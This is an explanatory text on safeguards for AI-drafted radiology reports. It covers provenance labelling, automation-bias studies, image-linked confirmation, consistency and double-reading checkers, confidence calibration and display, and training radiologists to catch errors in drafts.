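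The stored record can keep more detail than the report clinicians read. DICOM (2026), the technical standard for medical images and related documents, gives a structured report a flag with two values, "unverified" and "verified". A verified report must record who is accountable for its content and when it was verified. If a report includes content from an earlier document, with or without changes, it must refer to that document, so a hospital can store the AI draft separately and link the final report to it. A device can also be the author of a document. In DICOM's example, detection software writes a report, a technologist attests to it, and a physician then verifies it.

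The DICOM flag covers the whole document, but a newer proposal can also label parts of it. *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a draft guide to labelling data that AI has produced or influenced, published by HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health records (FHIR is HL7's data format). The label can apply to a whole record or, as in an example from HL7, to a single element such as the coded conclusion of a report. It means that AI was involved, which remains true after a radiologist has checked the text. Information about human review belongs in a separate provenance record, which the guide doesn't always require. A hospital that stores only the label will know later that AI contributed to the conclusion but not whether anyone confirmed it.

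Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, propose storing the source, review status and time for each element of a report, along with the software version where relevant. Both work for a company, Xylemed, and they have not tested the design clinically.

Such a record would help a department audit its radiologists' edits and might also change how they edit. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues tested this on an older form of AI advice. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan for possible lung cancer. They had no AI in the first session. In the others, they saw "normal" or "abnormal" from a simulated system that was wrong on 12 X-rays. The researchers told the radiologists either that the hospital file would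 keep the AI's result or that the result would be deleted. In one session, a box outlined the suspicious area on each X-ray that the AI called abnormal.

| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | False alarms when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
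| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists followed wrong AI advice slightly more often when they believed the result would stay on file. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels safer when any disagreement would be on record. The 5.5-percentage-point difference in false alarms was statistically significant, but it amounts to about two of 40 readings, from five radiologists and eight X-rays with a false alarm from the AI. The difference in missed cancers was not significant. Wrong advice raised errors sharply in every condition, and its effect was far larger than that of record-keeping.

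If the effect is real, a permanent log of rejected sentences could discourage radiologists from rejecting them. But a hospital needs to know what its radiologists reject to learn how often the drafts are wrong. It could keep the rejected text in a quality database outside the patient's file and tell radiologists who has access to it. Local law would determine whether a court could demand the database, and nobody has tested whether this arrangement would reassure radiologists.

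### Confirming findings on the image

The most direct check before signature is for the radiologist to confirm each abnormal finding where it appears on the image. For example, they click "Opacity in the left lower lung", the viewer shows that area beside the same area on the earlier X-ray, and they accept or correct the sentence. With an ordinary tick box, they could confirm the finding after reading only the text.

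Bernstein's experiment provides weak evidence that marking the location of findings helps. Readers missed fewer cancers when the AI boxed its abnormal findings, even though the X-rays with those cancers had no box. The researchers think the boxes saved effort on the X-rays that had them and left more attention for the others. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement.

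A location is most useful when the radiologist can inspect what the claim depends on. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a review of AI in heart ultrasound, distinguishes heatmaps from evidence that a doctor can verify, such as the outline the software used to measure a heart chamber. For the growing opacity, a radiologist could properly check "unchanged" using two outlines with their dimensions, but not using a heatmap over the left lung.

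This method works poorly for statements of normal findings, such as "No pleural effusion", because there is no single spot on the image to link them to. Kazemzadeh and Naderi accept that such sentences may have to rely on the radiologist's review and on consistency checks.

Marking unverified text can't reveal an omission, because the draft has no sentence about a missed finding to confirm. A radiologist could correct "unchanged" to "larger" in both parts of the invented draft, clear every mark, and still sign a report that doesn't mention the pneumothorax. Seeing no marks left may even make the radiologist more confident that the report is complete.

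### A search list, and where a form directs the eyes

To catch omissions, the software needs questions that don't come from the draft. For a patient with a new central line, a short search list might cover pneumothorax, fluid around the lung and the position of the line. The answers should start blank, because if they default to "no" or the AI fills them in, the radiologist is again being given a draft to approve.

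The gaze study by Khoobi and colleagues gives an idea of how such a list affects reading. Six residents and two medical students each reported the same 35 bedside chest X-rays three times, first in free text, then with the drop-down form, and finally with the form prefilled by the AI. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of six experts, using kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

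| Average per X-ray | Free text | Form | AI-prefilled form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting time | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Agreement with the experts (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Eyes resting on the report | 11.4 s | 4.8 s | 3.6 s |
| Eyes resting on the X-ray | 18.2 s | 11.3 s | 7.6 s |
| Eyes resting on the X-ray, novices only | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| Eyes resting on the X-ray, experienced residents only | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |

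The form accounted for 51 of the 63 seconds saved, and the AI accounted for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. Free text was probably slower here than in many hospitals because the readers typed with shortcuts instead of dictating.

Khoobi and colleagues conclude that structured reporting directs attention towards the image. The share of measured gaze on the X-ray did rise, from about 61 percent with free text to about 70 percent with the form. But the time spent looking at the X-ray fell by more than a third, and for novices it almost halved again when the AI filled in the form. That last drop was not statistically significant with four novices, and the AI-prefilled form always came last, after everyone had seen the X-rays twice. The experienced residents hardly changed how long they looked.

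The most relevant result for omissions is that readers using either version of the form concentrated on the middle and lower parts of the lungs, where the listed findings occur, and tended to give the tops less attention. The form had items for heart size, congestion, fluid, opacities and collapsed lung tissue, but none for pneumothorax. In the invented case, the pneumothorax is at the top of the right lung, where this form would not have prompted a reader to look.

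A search list therefore probably directs the search, and it may weaken the search for anything it leaves out. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers described the gaze maps without testing them statistically and readers couldn't zoom in. It is still a reason to choose the items by what would be dangerous to miss in that type of patient, and to end the list with an open question about anything else.

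### Blocking the signature

Software can block signing while the report still contains untouched AI text. Radiologists could get around a simple version of this rule by changing one word or pressing "accept all".

A block on wholly untouched drafts would also stop the wrong reports. Radiologists at Northwestern edited their drafts heavily, so the block would seldom affect them, even if they left a draft's one false sentence unchanged. The readers in the study by Hong and colleagues accepted most drafts unchanged, and the block would have stopped all of those reports, many of which presumably needed no change.

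A better trigger would be evidence that the radiologist has skipped a necessary step. The image viewer records whether anyone opened the earlier X-ray. If nobody did and the report contains the word "unchanged", the software could hold the signature and open the earlier X-ray beside the new one. This would catch radiologists who hadn't opened the earlier X-ray in that session, but not those who opened it without comparing the two. No published study appears to have tested this kind of block.

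### Software that checks the text

Consistency rules are the simplest automatic check. They can catch a fracture that is on the left in the findings and on the right in the impression, or a measurement in centimetres that should be in millimetres. But they miss an error that is consistent throughout a draft, so they would pass the invented draft, which calls the opacity unchanged in both sections.

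A language model can compare meanings, not just words, but this seems to help only moderately. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues tested both kinds of check on AI agents, which are language models that operate software by themselves. In 48 invented scenarios, six agents did paperwork such as recording whether someone had told the treating doctor about an urgent finding. Most scenarios also had a version in which one document contained a plausible mistake, such as the wrong side for a pneumothorax in a transfer letter.

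Severe errors occurred in 19.4 percent of attempts without extra checks, 16.7 percent with 11 fixed rules, and 13.2 percent with the rules and a language-model checker. The difference between the first two rates could be due to chance. When the documents contained a mistake, 17.4 percent of attempts had a severe error even with both safeguards on. The agents had usually opened the misleading document, and they often cited it as their source. The rules could establish that the source existed and was current, but they did not catch wrong statements from a valid source.

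Only 191 of the 595 blocks, or 32 percent, would have prevented a violation. The agents could revise and resubmit, so the unnecessary blocks did no detectable harm to their work, but a radiologist would have to read and dismiss each one. In about a quarter of the attempts where the software rightly blocked something, a severe error still remained at the end. Using a more capable model as the checker did not reduce errors further in the two agents the team tried it with.

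The experiment used only text, and no radiologist took part, so its error rates don't apply to drafts written from images. Similarly, language models can find errors that researchers have put into reports, but *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that this benchmark result doesn't show fewer errors in live reporting.

Other checkers compare sentences with the images. *CogRad* (2026) describes a drafting system that splits its own draft into sentences and scores each from 0 to 1, based on the sentence and features of the image. If any sentence scores below 0.5, the system re-examines the draft and can rewrite it, for up to two rounds, before the radiologist sees anything. This may remove some invented findings, but because the check starts from the sentences in the draft, it can miss findings the draft omits, as can a radiologist who confirms sentence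 by sentence.

Another method requires an existing report. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, trained models to check an AI statement against the patient's report and a cited reference text. They set each model to accept 90 percent of the supported statements in a test set, but the models still accepted 23.9 percent of the AI-written statements that the report contradicted. Models trained without contradicted examples accepted 83 percent of these statements. The models performed worst on fractures, where some were only slightly better than chance at telling which of two patients' reports a statement matched.

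Before signature, the draft is usually the only full report, and checking it against itself is pointless. The method would fit better with a read-first order, in which radiologists record their findings before seeing the draft. Software could then compare those findings with the draft and point out the contradiction about the opacity and the missing pneumothorax. This is an inference from how the method works, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did not test it.

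### A second AI reading after signature

Software can also find omissions by analyzing the images independently and comparing the result with the report. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, applied one such commercial product to 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, all with reports that radiologists had already signed. One part of the software looked for findings on each X-ray, another extracted the findings from the report, and the system flagged any important finding missing from the report.

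The software flagged 5,289 X-rays, or 21.1 percent. A radiologist employed by its developer, Oxipit, reviewed these and kept 47. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 of those as clinically relevant misses, about 0.1 percent of the X-rays. The misses were 25 lung nodules or masses, six pneumothoraces and four areas of consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). All six pneumothoraces were small and at the top of the lung, like the one in the invented case.

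The 0.1 percent excludes everything the software also missed and anything the reviewer wrongly dismissed, so it is not the radiologists' true miss rate. The reviewer averaged about three seconds per flagged X-ray and couldn't see earlier examinations.

About one in 150 flags led to a confirmed miss. The first review took less than five hours in total, or under nine minutes for each miss that the hospitals confirmed. Finding a missed lung cancer can easily justify that time. The review was quick because one person went through the flags in batches, when no other work was waiting for an answer.

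If the same software ran before signature, it would interrupt a radiologist about 21 times per 100 X-rays. At 100 X-rays a day, it would reveal a relevant miss about once every seven working days. By then the radiologist would have dismissed around 150 warnings, and might well dismiss the next one without looking. This is alarm fatigue, a form of habituation in which each warning also interrupts the work. In *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, a commentary for the European Society of Radiology, Topff likewise favours checking after the report is final because it leaves the first reading undisturbed. He also wants future versions to send fewer cases for human review.

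When a hospital checks a report after signature, another doctor may already have acted on it, and a small pneumothorax can grow within hours. The hospital should therefore check urgent findings within minutes of signature and correct any errors in an addendum.

The radiologists in this study did not work from AI drafts, and the results could be better or worse for those who do. Some false flags arose because a report used vague phrases such as "known extensive disease" instead of listing each finding. Drafts that name every finding might reduce these. But the AI that checks the report can only help if it makes different mistakes from the AI that drafted it. If the same model does both, it will probably miss the same pneumothorax twice. Even separate models may miss the same small pneumothoraces.

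### Clicks against caught errors

Checks before signature use up some of the time that drafts save. If a draft has two abnormal findings that take 3 seconds each to confirm, and a search list has five items that take 2 seconds each, the checks add 16 seconds. On 100 X-rays, they would cut the time saved at Northwestern's rate from 49 minutes to about 22. A radiologist should search the images anyway, so part of those 16 seconds replaces work that a careful reader already does.

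A draft that needs few changes can still need a full check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-written reports on patients with chronic diseases. They changed an estimated 8.3 percent of the content but rated the process as no faster than their usual practice, because they still had to verify everything. The comparison relies on their ratings rather than measured times, and the reports did not describe images.

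A radiologist who dismissed each of the 21 daily flags in 3 seconds would lose only about a minute a day, but the greater harm is that they would learn to ignore the warnings, including the correct ones. Departments should therefore interrupt radiologists only for problems that are rare and easy to settle, such as a left-right conflict or the word "unchanged" in a report when nobody has opened the earlier X-ray. Flags from a checker that is wrong 150 times out of 151 should go to a separate queue, to be reviewed by someone who has time to look at them.

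## Showing how sure the AI is

A draft can also show how likely each statement is to be right. In the invented chest X-ray case, the software might put 95 percent beside the position of the central line and 55 percent beside the "unchanged" opacity, so the radiologist would know to look harder at the opacity. Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment with simulated categories, recommended showing confidence as a safeguard against automation bias, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), but his experiment did not test this. Showing confidence can work only if wrong statements get lower numbers than right ones and radiologists keep checking the statements with high numbers.

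### Where the number comes from

Confidence scores can come from a classifier, a model that detects particular findings and gives each a score, such as 0.83 for a lung opacity. The software attaches each score to the matching sentence in the draft report. But a classifier covers only a fixed list of findings, and it may have no score for "unchanged" or for the position of a line.

Software can also write the report several times and compare the drafts. In *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) sampled ten extra drafts for each X-ray. They scored the uncertainty of each sentence in the original draft as the share of its medical facts missing from an extra draft, averaged over all ten. Suppose a sentence contains two facts, that there is an opacity and that it hasn't changed. If all ten extra drafts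 mention the opacity but only four call it unchanged, six drafts lack half of the facts, and the sentence's uncertainty is 6 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.3. This works with any drafting model, but it requires eleven drafts instead of one, and a mistake that the model repeats in every draft doesn't raise the score.

A separate model can score how well each sentence matches the image. A probe is a checker that needs less computing power. It is a small network that uses the drafting model's internal activity to predict whether the output is right.

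Finally, the drafting model can state its confidence as a number. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this after each report or each sentence. If the model states confidence p in a sentence, its reward is log(p) when the sentence is right and log(1 − p) when it is wrong. For sentences that are right 60 percent of the time, stating 0.9 gives an average reward of 0.6 × log(0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.1) = −0.98, while stating 0.6 gives −0.67. This is the highest possible average, so the training pushes the stated confidence towards the true rate.

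How confident general-purpose chatbots without such training sound is a poor guide to whether they are right. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test that added points for confident right answers and deducted them for confident wrong ones. Radiologists outscored every model in the test.

### Why word probabilities are not enough

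A language model writes a report one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for everything that could come next. Getting these probabilities takes no extra computation, but they measure how likely the wording is, not how likely it is that a finding is present.

Suppose the model has written "Opacity in the left lower lung," and the probabilities for the next word are 0.40 for "unchanged", 0.35 for "stable", 0.15 for "similar" and 0.10 for "larger". The model writes "unchanged", which has a probability of only 0.40, although the first three words mean the same thing here and have a combined probability of 0.90. A word can also have a high probability when it is wrong. After "No pleural effusion or", the word "pneumothorax" might have a probability of 0.97 even for a patient who has a pneumothorax, because radiologists write that phrase so often.

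*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) separates uncertainty about words from uncertainty about meaning, and notes that measuring uncertainty about meaning always requires sampling several answers. The result still describes only what the model tends to write. Finding out how often such statements are right requires comparing them with cases where the truth is known.

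### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct statements. If the software gives 200 sentences a confidence of 80 percent, about 160 of them should be right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the statements into groups with similar confidence and add up the following quantity over all the groups:

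(n / N) × |a − p|

Here n is the number of statements in the group, N is the number of all statements, a is the share of the group that is correct, and p is the group's average confidence. An ECE of 0 is perfect. This is a small example with 100 sentences:

| Stated confidence (p) | Sentences (n) | Correct | Share correct (a) | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 |
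| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.3 × 0 = 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.09. The software's confidence is not below its accuracy in any group, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 9 percentage points on average.

To be useful, the scores have to separate right sentences from wrong ones as well as have a low ECE. In the example, 67 of the 100 sentences are correct, so software that put 67 percent beside every sentence would have an ECE of zero, but the radiologist couldn't tell which ones to check. A common measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right sentence has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

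### How well the scores find wrong text

Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared several sources of confidence on chest X-ray reports drafted by a small model. They scored the quality of each report from 0 to 1 by automatically comparing it with the radiologist's report.

| Source of confidence for the whole report | ECE | Correlation with report quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average word probability | 0.531 | 0.340 |
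| Agreement between repeated drafts | 0.436 | 0.333 |
| Model's true-or-false check of its own report | 0.399 | 0.166 |
| Probe | 0.121 | 0.372 |
| Model's stated confidence, no extra training | 0.642 | 0.136 |
| Model's stated confidence, after training | 0.106 | 0.431 |

Without training, the model's stated confidence was close to useless. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.64, meaning that it typically stated about 90 percent confidence in reports that scored 0.26. Word probabilities were also far too high, but they tracked quality almost as well as the probe did. A developer could lower such numbers with a correction fitted to old cases. This would improve the ECE but would not help the software tell good reports from bad ones.

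The scores for individual sentences, which are the ones radiologists need, were worse. Training lowered the ECE for sentences from 0.438 to 0.239 and raised the AUROC from 0.558 to 0.633, which is still not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. According to the published counts, if the software marked every sentence whose confidence score was below 6 out of 10, it would mark about 27 percent of the text and cover about 33 percent of the sentences that the radiologist's report did not support. Marking the same amount of text at random would cover about 27 percent of them.

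The radiologist's report supported only 42 percent of this model's sentences, and only 64 percent of those with the maximum confidence. Some of the unsupported sentences may have been true, because radiologists don't write down everything they see. A commercial drafting model should do better. Bani-Harouni and colleagues advise flagging doubtful sentences rather than deleting them, because deletion also removes correct findings.

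Repeated drafts gave more encouraging results for individual sentences. In 82.9 percent of the reports that Wang and colleagues examined, the most uncertain sentence was also the least accurate. The least uncertain sentence was the most accurate in only 59.1 percent, because the model repeated some invented statements across drafts. The method is therefore better at identifying text that needs checking than text that is safe, which is a good reason not to colour the least uncertain sentences green.

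The method would probably not help with the invented patient's pneumothorax. Across all reports, the correlation between a report's uncertainty and its quality was −0.53, so more uncertain reports tended to be worse. Among reports with a pneumothorax, the correlation was only −0.08, so uncertainty was almost unrelated to quality. Wang and colleagues think the model had seen too few pneumothoraces in training. They also acknowledge that their sentence scores don't account for omissions, which is a limit of any score attached to a sentence.

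### Ways to show it

The same confidence value can appear on the screen in several forms. The effects on attention listed in the table are mostly inferences, because no published experiment seems to have compared all these forms on draft reports.

| Display | Example | Likely effect on attention | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | "Opacity unchanged (62%)" | Spreads it over every sentence | Eight numbers per draft take time to read, and 62 looks meaningfully different from 66 |
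| Band | "Low", "medium" or "high" | Moves it to the low band | Near the cut-off, a tiny change in score changes the label |
| Highlighting of doubtful sentences only | "Opacity unchanged" in yellow | Draws it to a few sentences | Everything else looks safe |
| Hedged wording | "Opacity probably unchanged" | Has little effect, because hedges are common in reports | The hedge can stay in the signed report |
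| Link to the image | A click opens both X-rays at the left lower lung | Moves it from the text to the image | There is no region to show for a missed finding |

Cut-offs affect what readers report. In the veterinary experiment, readers were much more likely to report findings just above the cut-off for a red triangle than those just below it. A band would presumably have a similar effect at each border.

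Hedged wording is the least reliable way to express the AI's uncertainty, even though it looks natural in a report. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) counts 155,542 hedging terms in 276,778 chest X-ray reports, and nearly half of them are "likely", "may" or "appears". A model trained on such reports learns where radiologists write "likely". As Bani-Harouni and colleagues point out, this copies the way radiologists express doubt and does not measure the model's own uncertainty. The strength of a hedge also depends on the rest of the sentence. In an example from *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), "probably pneumonia" conveys a different certainty from "probably pneumonia given patient history". If the hedge stays in the signed report, a ward doctor will take it for the radiologist's doubt about the patient.

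Highlighting needs the most care, because it helps by drawing attention to the doubtful sentences but can also draw attention away from errors in the others. *Trust It or Not* (2021) already coloured the sentences of generated reports by their uncertainty so that doctors could recheck the doubtful ones. Better uncertainty scores alone won't show whether doctors check the uncoloured sentences less carefully, so that has to be studied with readers.

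### What readers do with a confidence value

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) give the clearest warning in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant with help from an AI that was right 81 percent of the time. They report that high confidence scores increased trust but led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. Low scores made the clinicians agree with the AI less and take longer, as a designer would hope. Everyone saw the displays in a set order, ten images at a time, so practice and fatigue could have affected the results.

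Showing radiologists the AI's certainty helped in a study of suspicious breast findings, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*. Only four radiologists answered its questionnaire, and all of them said that the AI's certainty affected their willingness to change a classification. They reported that a certainty of 70 to 80 percent, together with a plausible heatmap, made them revise their first decision. A well-calibrated AI is wrong about a quarter of the time at that level, so radiologists who always deferred to it would accept those errors too.

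Other studies measured trust or speed, which can't show whether readers caught more errors. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on MRI scans of the spine. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. They may have gone straight to the parts the AI was unsure about, or been reassured and checked less. Residents' trust rose the most, from 2.8 to 3.7, and in the mammography experiments junior readers were the most likely to follow wrong advice.

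A high confidence value may also make readers surer of themselves, though the effect seems small. Clinicians in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* rated their own confidence at 7.82 when the AI displayed high confidence and 7.69 when it was uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment outside medicine, found a similar small rise.

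AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 study in *Radiology* in which ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases with help from language models. In one setup, a model worked from a radiologist's description of the images and was right 76 percent of the time. In the other, a model received the images themselves and was right 27 percent of the time. High model confidence was strongly associated with readers using the advice well, with an odds ratio of 3.82. But the model may simply have been right more often when its confidence was high, in which case even readers who followed all of its confident advice would have appeared to use it well. Because the study compared a strong setup with a weak one, it also can't show what happens when a hospital adds a confidence value to the same drafts.

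Expertise protected readers more clearly, roughly halving the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). Readers' own confidence helped a little (0.80). Model confidence was also less strongly associated with good use of the advice among experts. A department that relies on showing the AI's confidence to protect its junior readers may therefore be showing it to those least able to tell when a confident statement is wrong.

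### Explanations and links to the image

The same study found that better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the model suggested the wrong tumour but described the scan persuasively, and four of five readers accepted its answer. In another, three of five readers started with a wrong diagnosis, but all five were right after seeing the model's well-argued answer.

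The format of an explanation also affects how people use AI suggestions. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* found, in an experiment with 101 American radiologists, that step-by-step explanations written by AI led to the best accuracy, while a list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This is a problem for draft reports because an impression often contains such a list. Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning increased over-reliance on wrong suggestions about tutoring, while highlighting in the text made no significant difference.

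The most relevant experiment on links between text and image took place in 2022. Each of 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, looked at eight chest X-rays and then received findings and an impression from a simulated AI. They could accept, edit or reject the text, much as they would with a draft. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random. Some physicians saw boxes around the relevant parts of the X-ray, while the others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis from another patient.

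| Correct diagnoses | Boxes on the X-ray | Example from another patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI text was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI text was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Wrong text was assigned to X-rays at random, so harder cases cannot explain the drop. The boxes helped when the text was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Physicians with boxes also spent less time on the advice and moved towards it faster, whether or not it was right. Every group got some explanation, so the results don't show whether boxes are better than plain text.

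The researchers also gave each piece of advice a confidence value, drawn at random between 65 and 94 percent, so the value was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. It had no significant effect on how confident the physicians were or how useful they found the advice. When the advice was correct, however, boxes made non-radiologists more accurate only if the stated confidence was high, and radiologists more accurate only if it was low. The confidence value may not have caused this difference, because the boxes were also tighter when it was high.

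Links to sources can reassure people even when the sources don't settle the question. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI answer and links to its sources. They also judged whether the sources supported the answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

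| Situation | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept own answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to back the AI's wrong one. The sources may not have changed their minds, because a physician already inclined to accept the AI's answer may have read the source more generously. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which links to sources were associated with less over-reliance, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

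In draft reports, the effect of a link may depend on what it opens. For example, a draft might say "Opacity in the left lower lung, unchanged" when the opacity is real but has changed. A link that opens only the new X-ray, with a box around the opacity, shows that the opacity is there, but may make the whole sentence look confirmed. A link that also opens the earlier X-ray should avoid this, although nobody seems to have tested the two kinds of link against each other.

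### When the marks change nothing

Highlighting can fail even when the scores are good. Suppose a set of drafts contains 1,000 sentences, of which 50 are wrong. The software marks 100 sentences as doubtful, and 30 of these are wrong. The marked tenth of the text then contains 60 percent of the errors, a much better result than the trained sentence scores described earlier would give, but the other 20 errors are unmarked.

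The radiologist catches 70 percent of the wrong sentences when the draft doesn't mark where the AI is unsure. Adding marks raises the catch rate to 90 percent in marked text but lowers it to 40 percent in unmarked text, because the radiologist checks unmarked text less.

| Sentences | Wrong | Caught without marks | Caught with marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 marked doubtful | 30 | 21 | 27 |
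| 900 unmarked | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 35 | 35 |

The radiologist catches 35 errors either way. The catch rates are assumptions, since no published study appears to report them separately for marked and unmarked sentences, but the example shows how much the total depends on checking the unmarked text. If the catch rate for unmarked text fell only to 60 percent, the total would rise to 39. If the radiologist stopped checking unmarked text, the total would drop to 27.

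If the marks cover fewer of the wrong sentences, the radiologist has to check the unmarked sentences more carefully. Suppose only 15 of the 50 wrong sentences were marked. A radiologist who caught 90 percent of those would catch 13 or 14, and would then have to catch about 61 percent of the other 35 to do as well as without marks.

In the table, 15 errors go uncaught with or without marks, but they are not all the same errors. The number in sentences that the software scored as safe rises from 6 without marks to 12 with them. A later check that used the same scores would miss those 12 too.

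The radiologist in the example might also finish sooner with marks, so a department that measured only speed and total errors would consider the marks a success. But those 1,000 sentences do not include the findings that the drafts left out. If a radiologist who checks unmarked text less carefully also searches the images less, more of those omissions will reach the signed reports, and the marks will have made the reports worse.

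## Training radiologists to check drafts

Marks and confidence scores can show radiologists where to look, but radiologists still have to look there and judge what they see. Many authors recommend training for this, but no published trial seems to have randomly assigned radiologists to training or no training and then counted how many wrong drafts they corrected. The closest evidence comes from doctors who used chatbots and from psychology experiments with students and paid volunteers, so applying it to draft reports is an inference.

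### What training has to change

Radiologists need to know where their own hospital's system fails, because a general reminder that AI makes mistakes doesn't help them decide what to check. For example, nearly all the pneumothoraxes that Northwestern's screening tool missed were small or doubtful, and a radiologist who knows this has a reason to zoom in on the tops of the lungs.

The same software can be good at one task and poor at a similar one. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a program that guides beginners through a heart ultrasound. Nurses using it obtained adequate images of the left ventricle in 98.8 percent of patients, but of the inferior vena cava, a large vein, in only 57.5 percent. According to the review, an update can also change how software performs, so a department has to repeat this part of the training when it installs a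 new version. Pesapane wants residents to ask which patients and which manufacturers' equipment the training data came from, because these affect where a system is weak.

Training should also teach radiologists to search the images in a fixed order, whatever the draft says. A radiologist who instead checks the draft sentence by sentence looks only at the areas it mentions. On a chest X-ray, the order might be lines and tubes, the tops of the lungs, the rest of the lungs, the heart, the bones and finally the earlier examination.

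Radiologists miss findings for similar reasons when they work without AI. In an analysis of delayed diagnoses cited by Sorantin and colleagues, the radiologist found one abnormality and did not pursue others in 44 percent of cases. The finding lay outside the main area of interest in 14 percent, and the radiologist had not consulted earlier examinations or reports in 11 percent. A case could have several causes. A fixed search addresses all three of these, but nobody seems to have tested whether it helps radiologists catch errors in AI drafts.

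Radiologists also need practice with feedback, because they rarely get feedback in ordinary work. Few errors lead to an addendum, so a radiologist who signs a wrong draft usually never hears about it and cannot tell whether their checking works.

### A practice session

In a pilot described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked on a diagnostic exercise with a built-in chatbot. A session for radiologists could follow the same plan with draft reports. The version below uses elements from reader studies, and nobody has tested it as training.

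1. The organiser chooses 40 old chest X-rays whose findings are known from later scans or an expert panel. Each radiologist reports them without AI, using the fixed search order.
2. At least four weeks later, the gap used in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the radiologist gets the same X-rays with drafts. Half of the drafts are correct, and the other half each contain one seeded error. The radiologist doesn't know how many are wrong, and edits and signs at normal speed.
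3. The software shows the unaided report, the draft, the signed report and the correct answer side by side.
4. The radiologist returns to the images for every error that got through, and tries to work out whether they never looked at the spot or looked and deferred to the draft.
5. The group discusses a few of the errors. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recommends a similar exercise, in which senior residents present selected mistakes to junior ones.

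One radiologist's results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Seeded error | Number | Caught with the draft | Correct on the same point without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed finding | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| False comparison | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Invented finding | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong side or severity | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 20 | 12 | 17 |

The overall catch rate is 60 percent, but the first row is more useful for choosing training. This radiologist can recognise most of these abnormalities without AI but overlooks them when the draft leaves them out, so they should practise searching images. If they had also found only three of the eight without AI, they would need ordinary teaching on what a small pneumothorax looks like.

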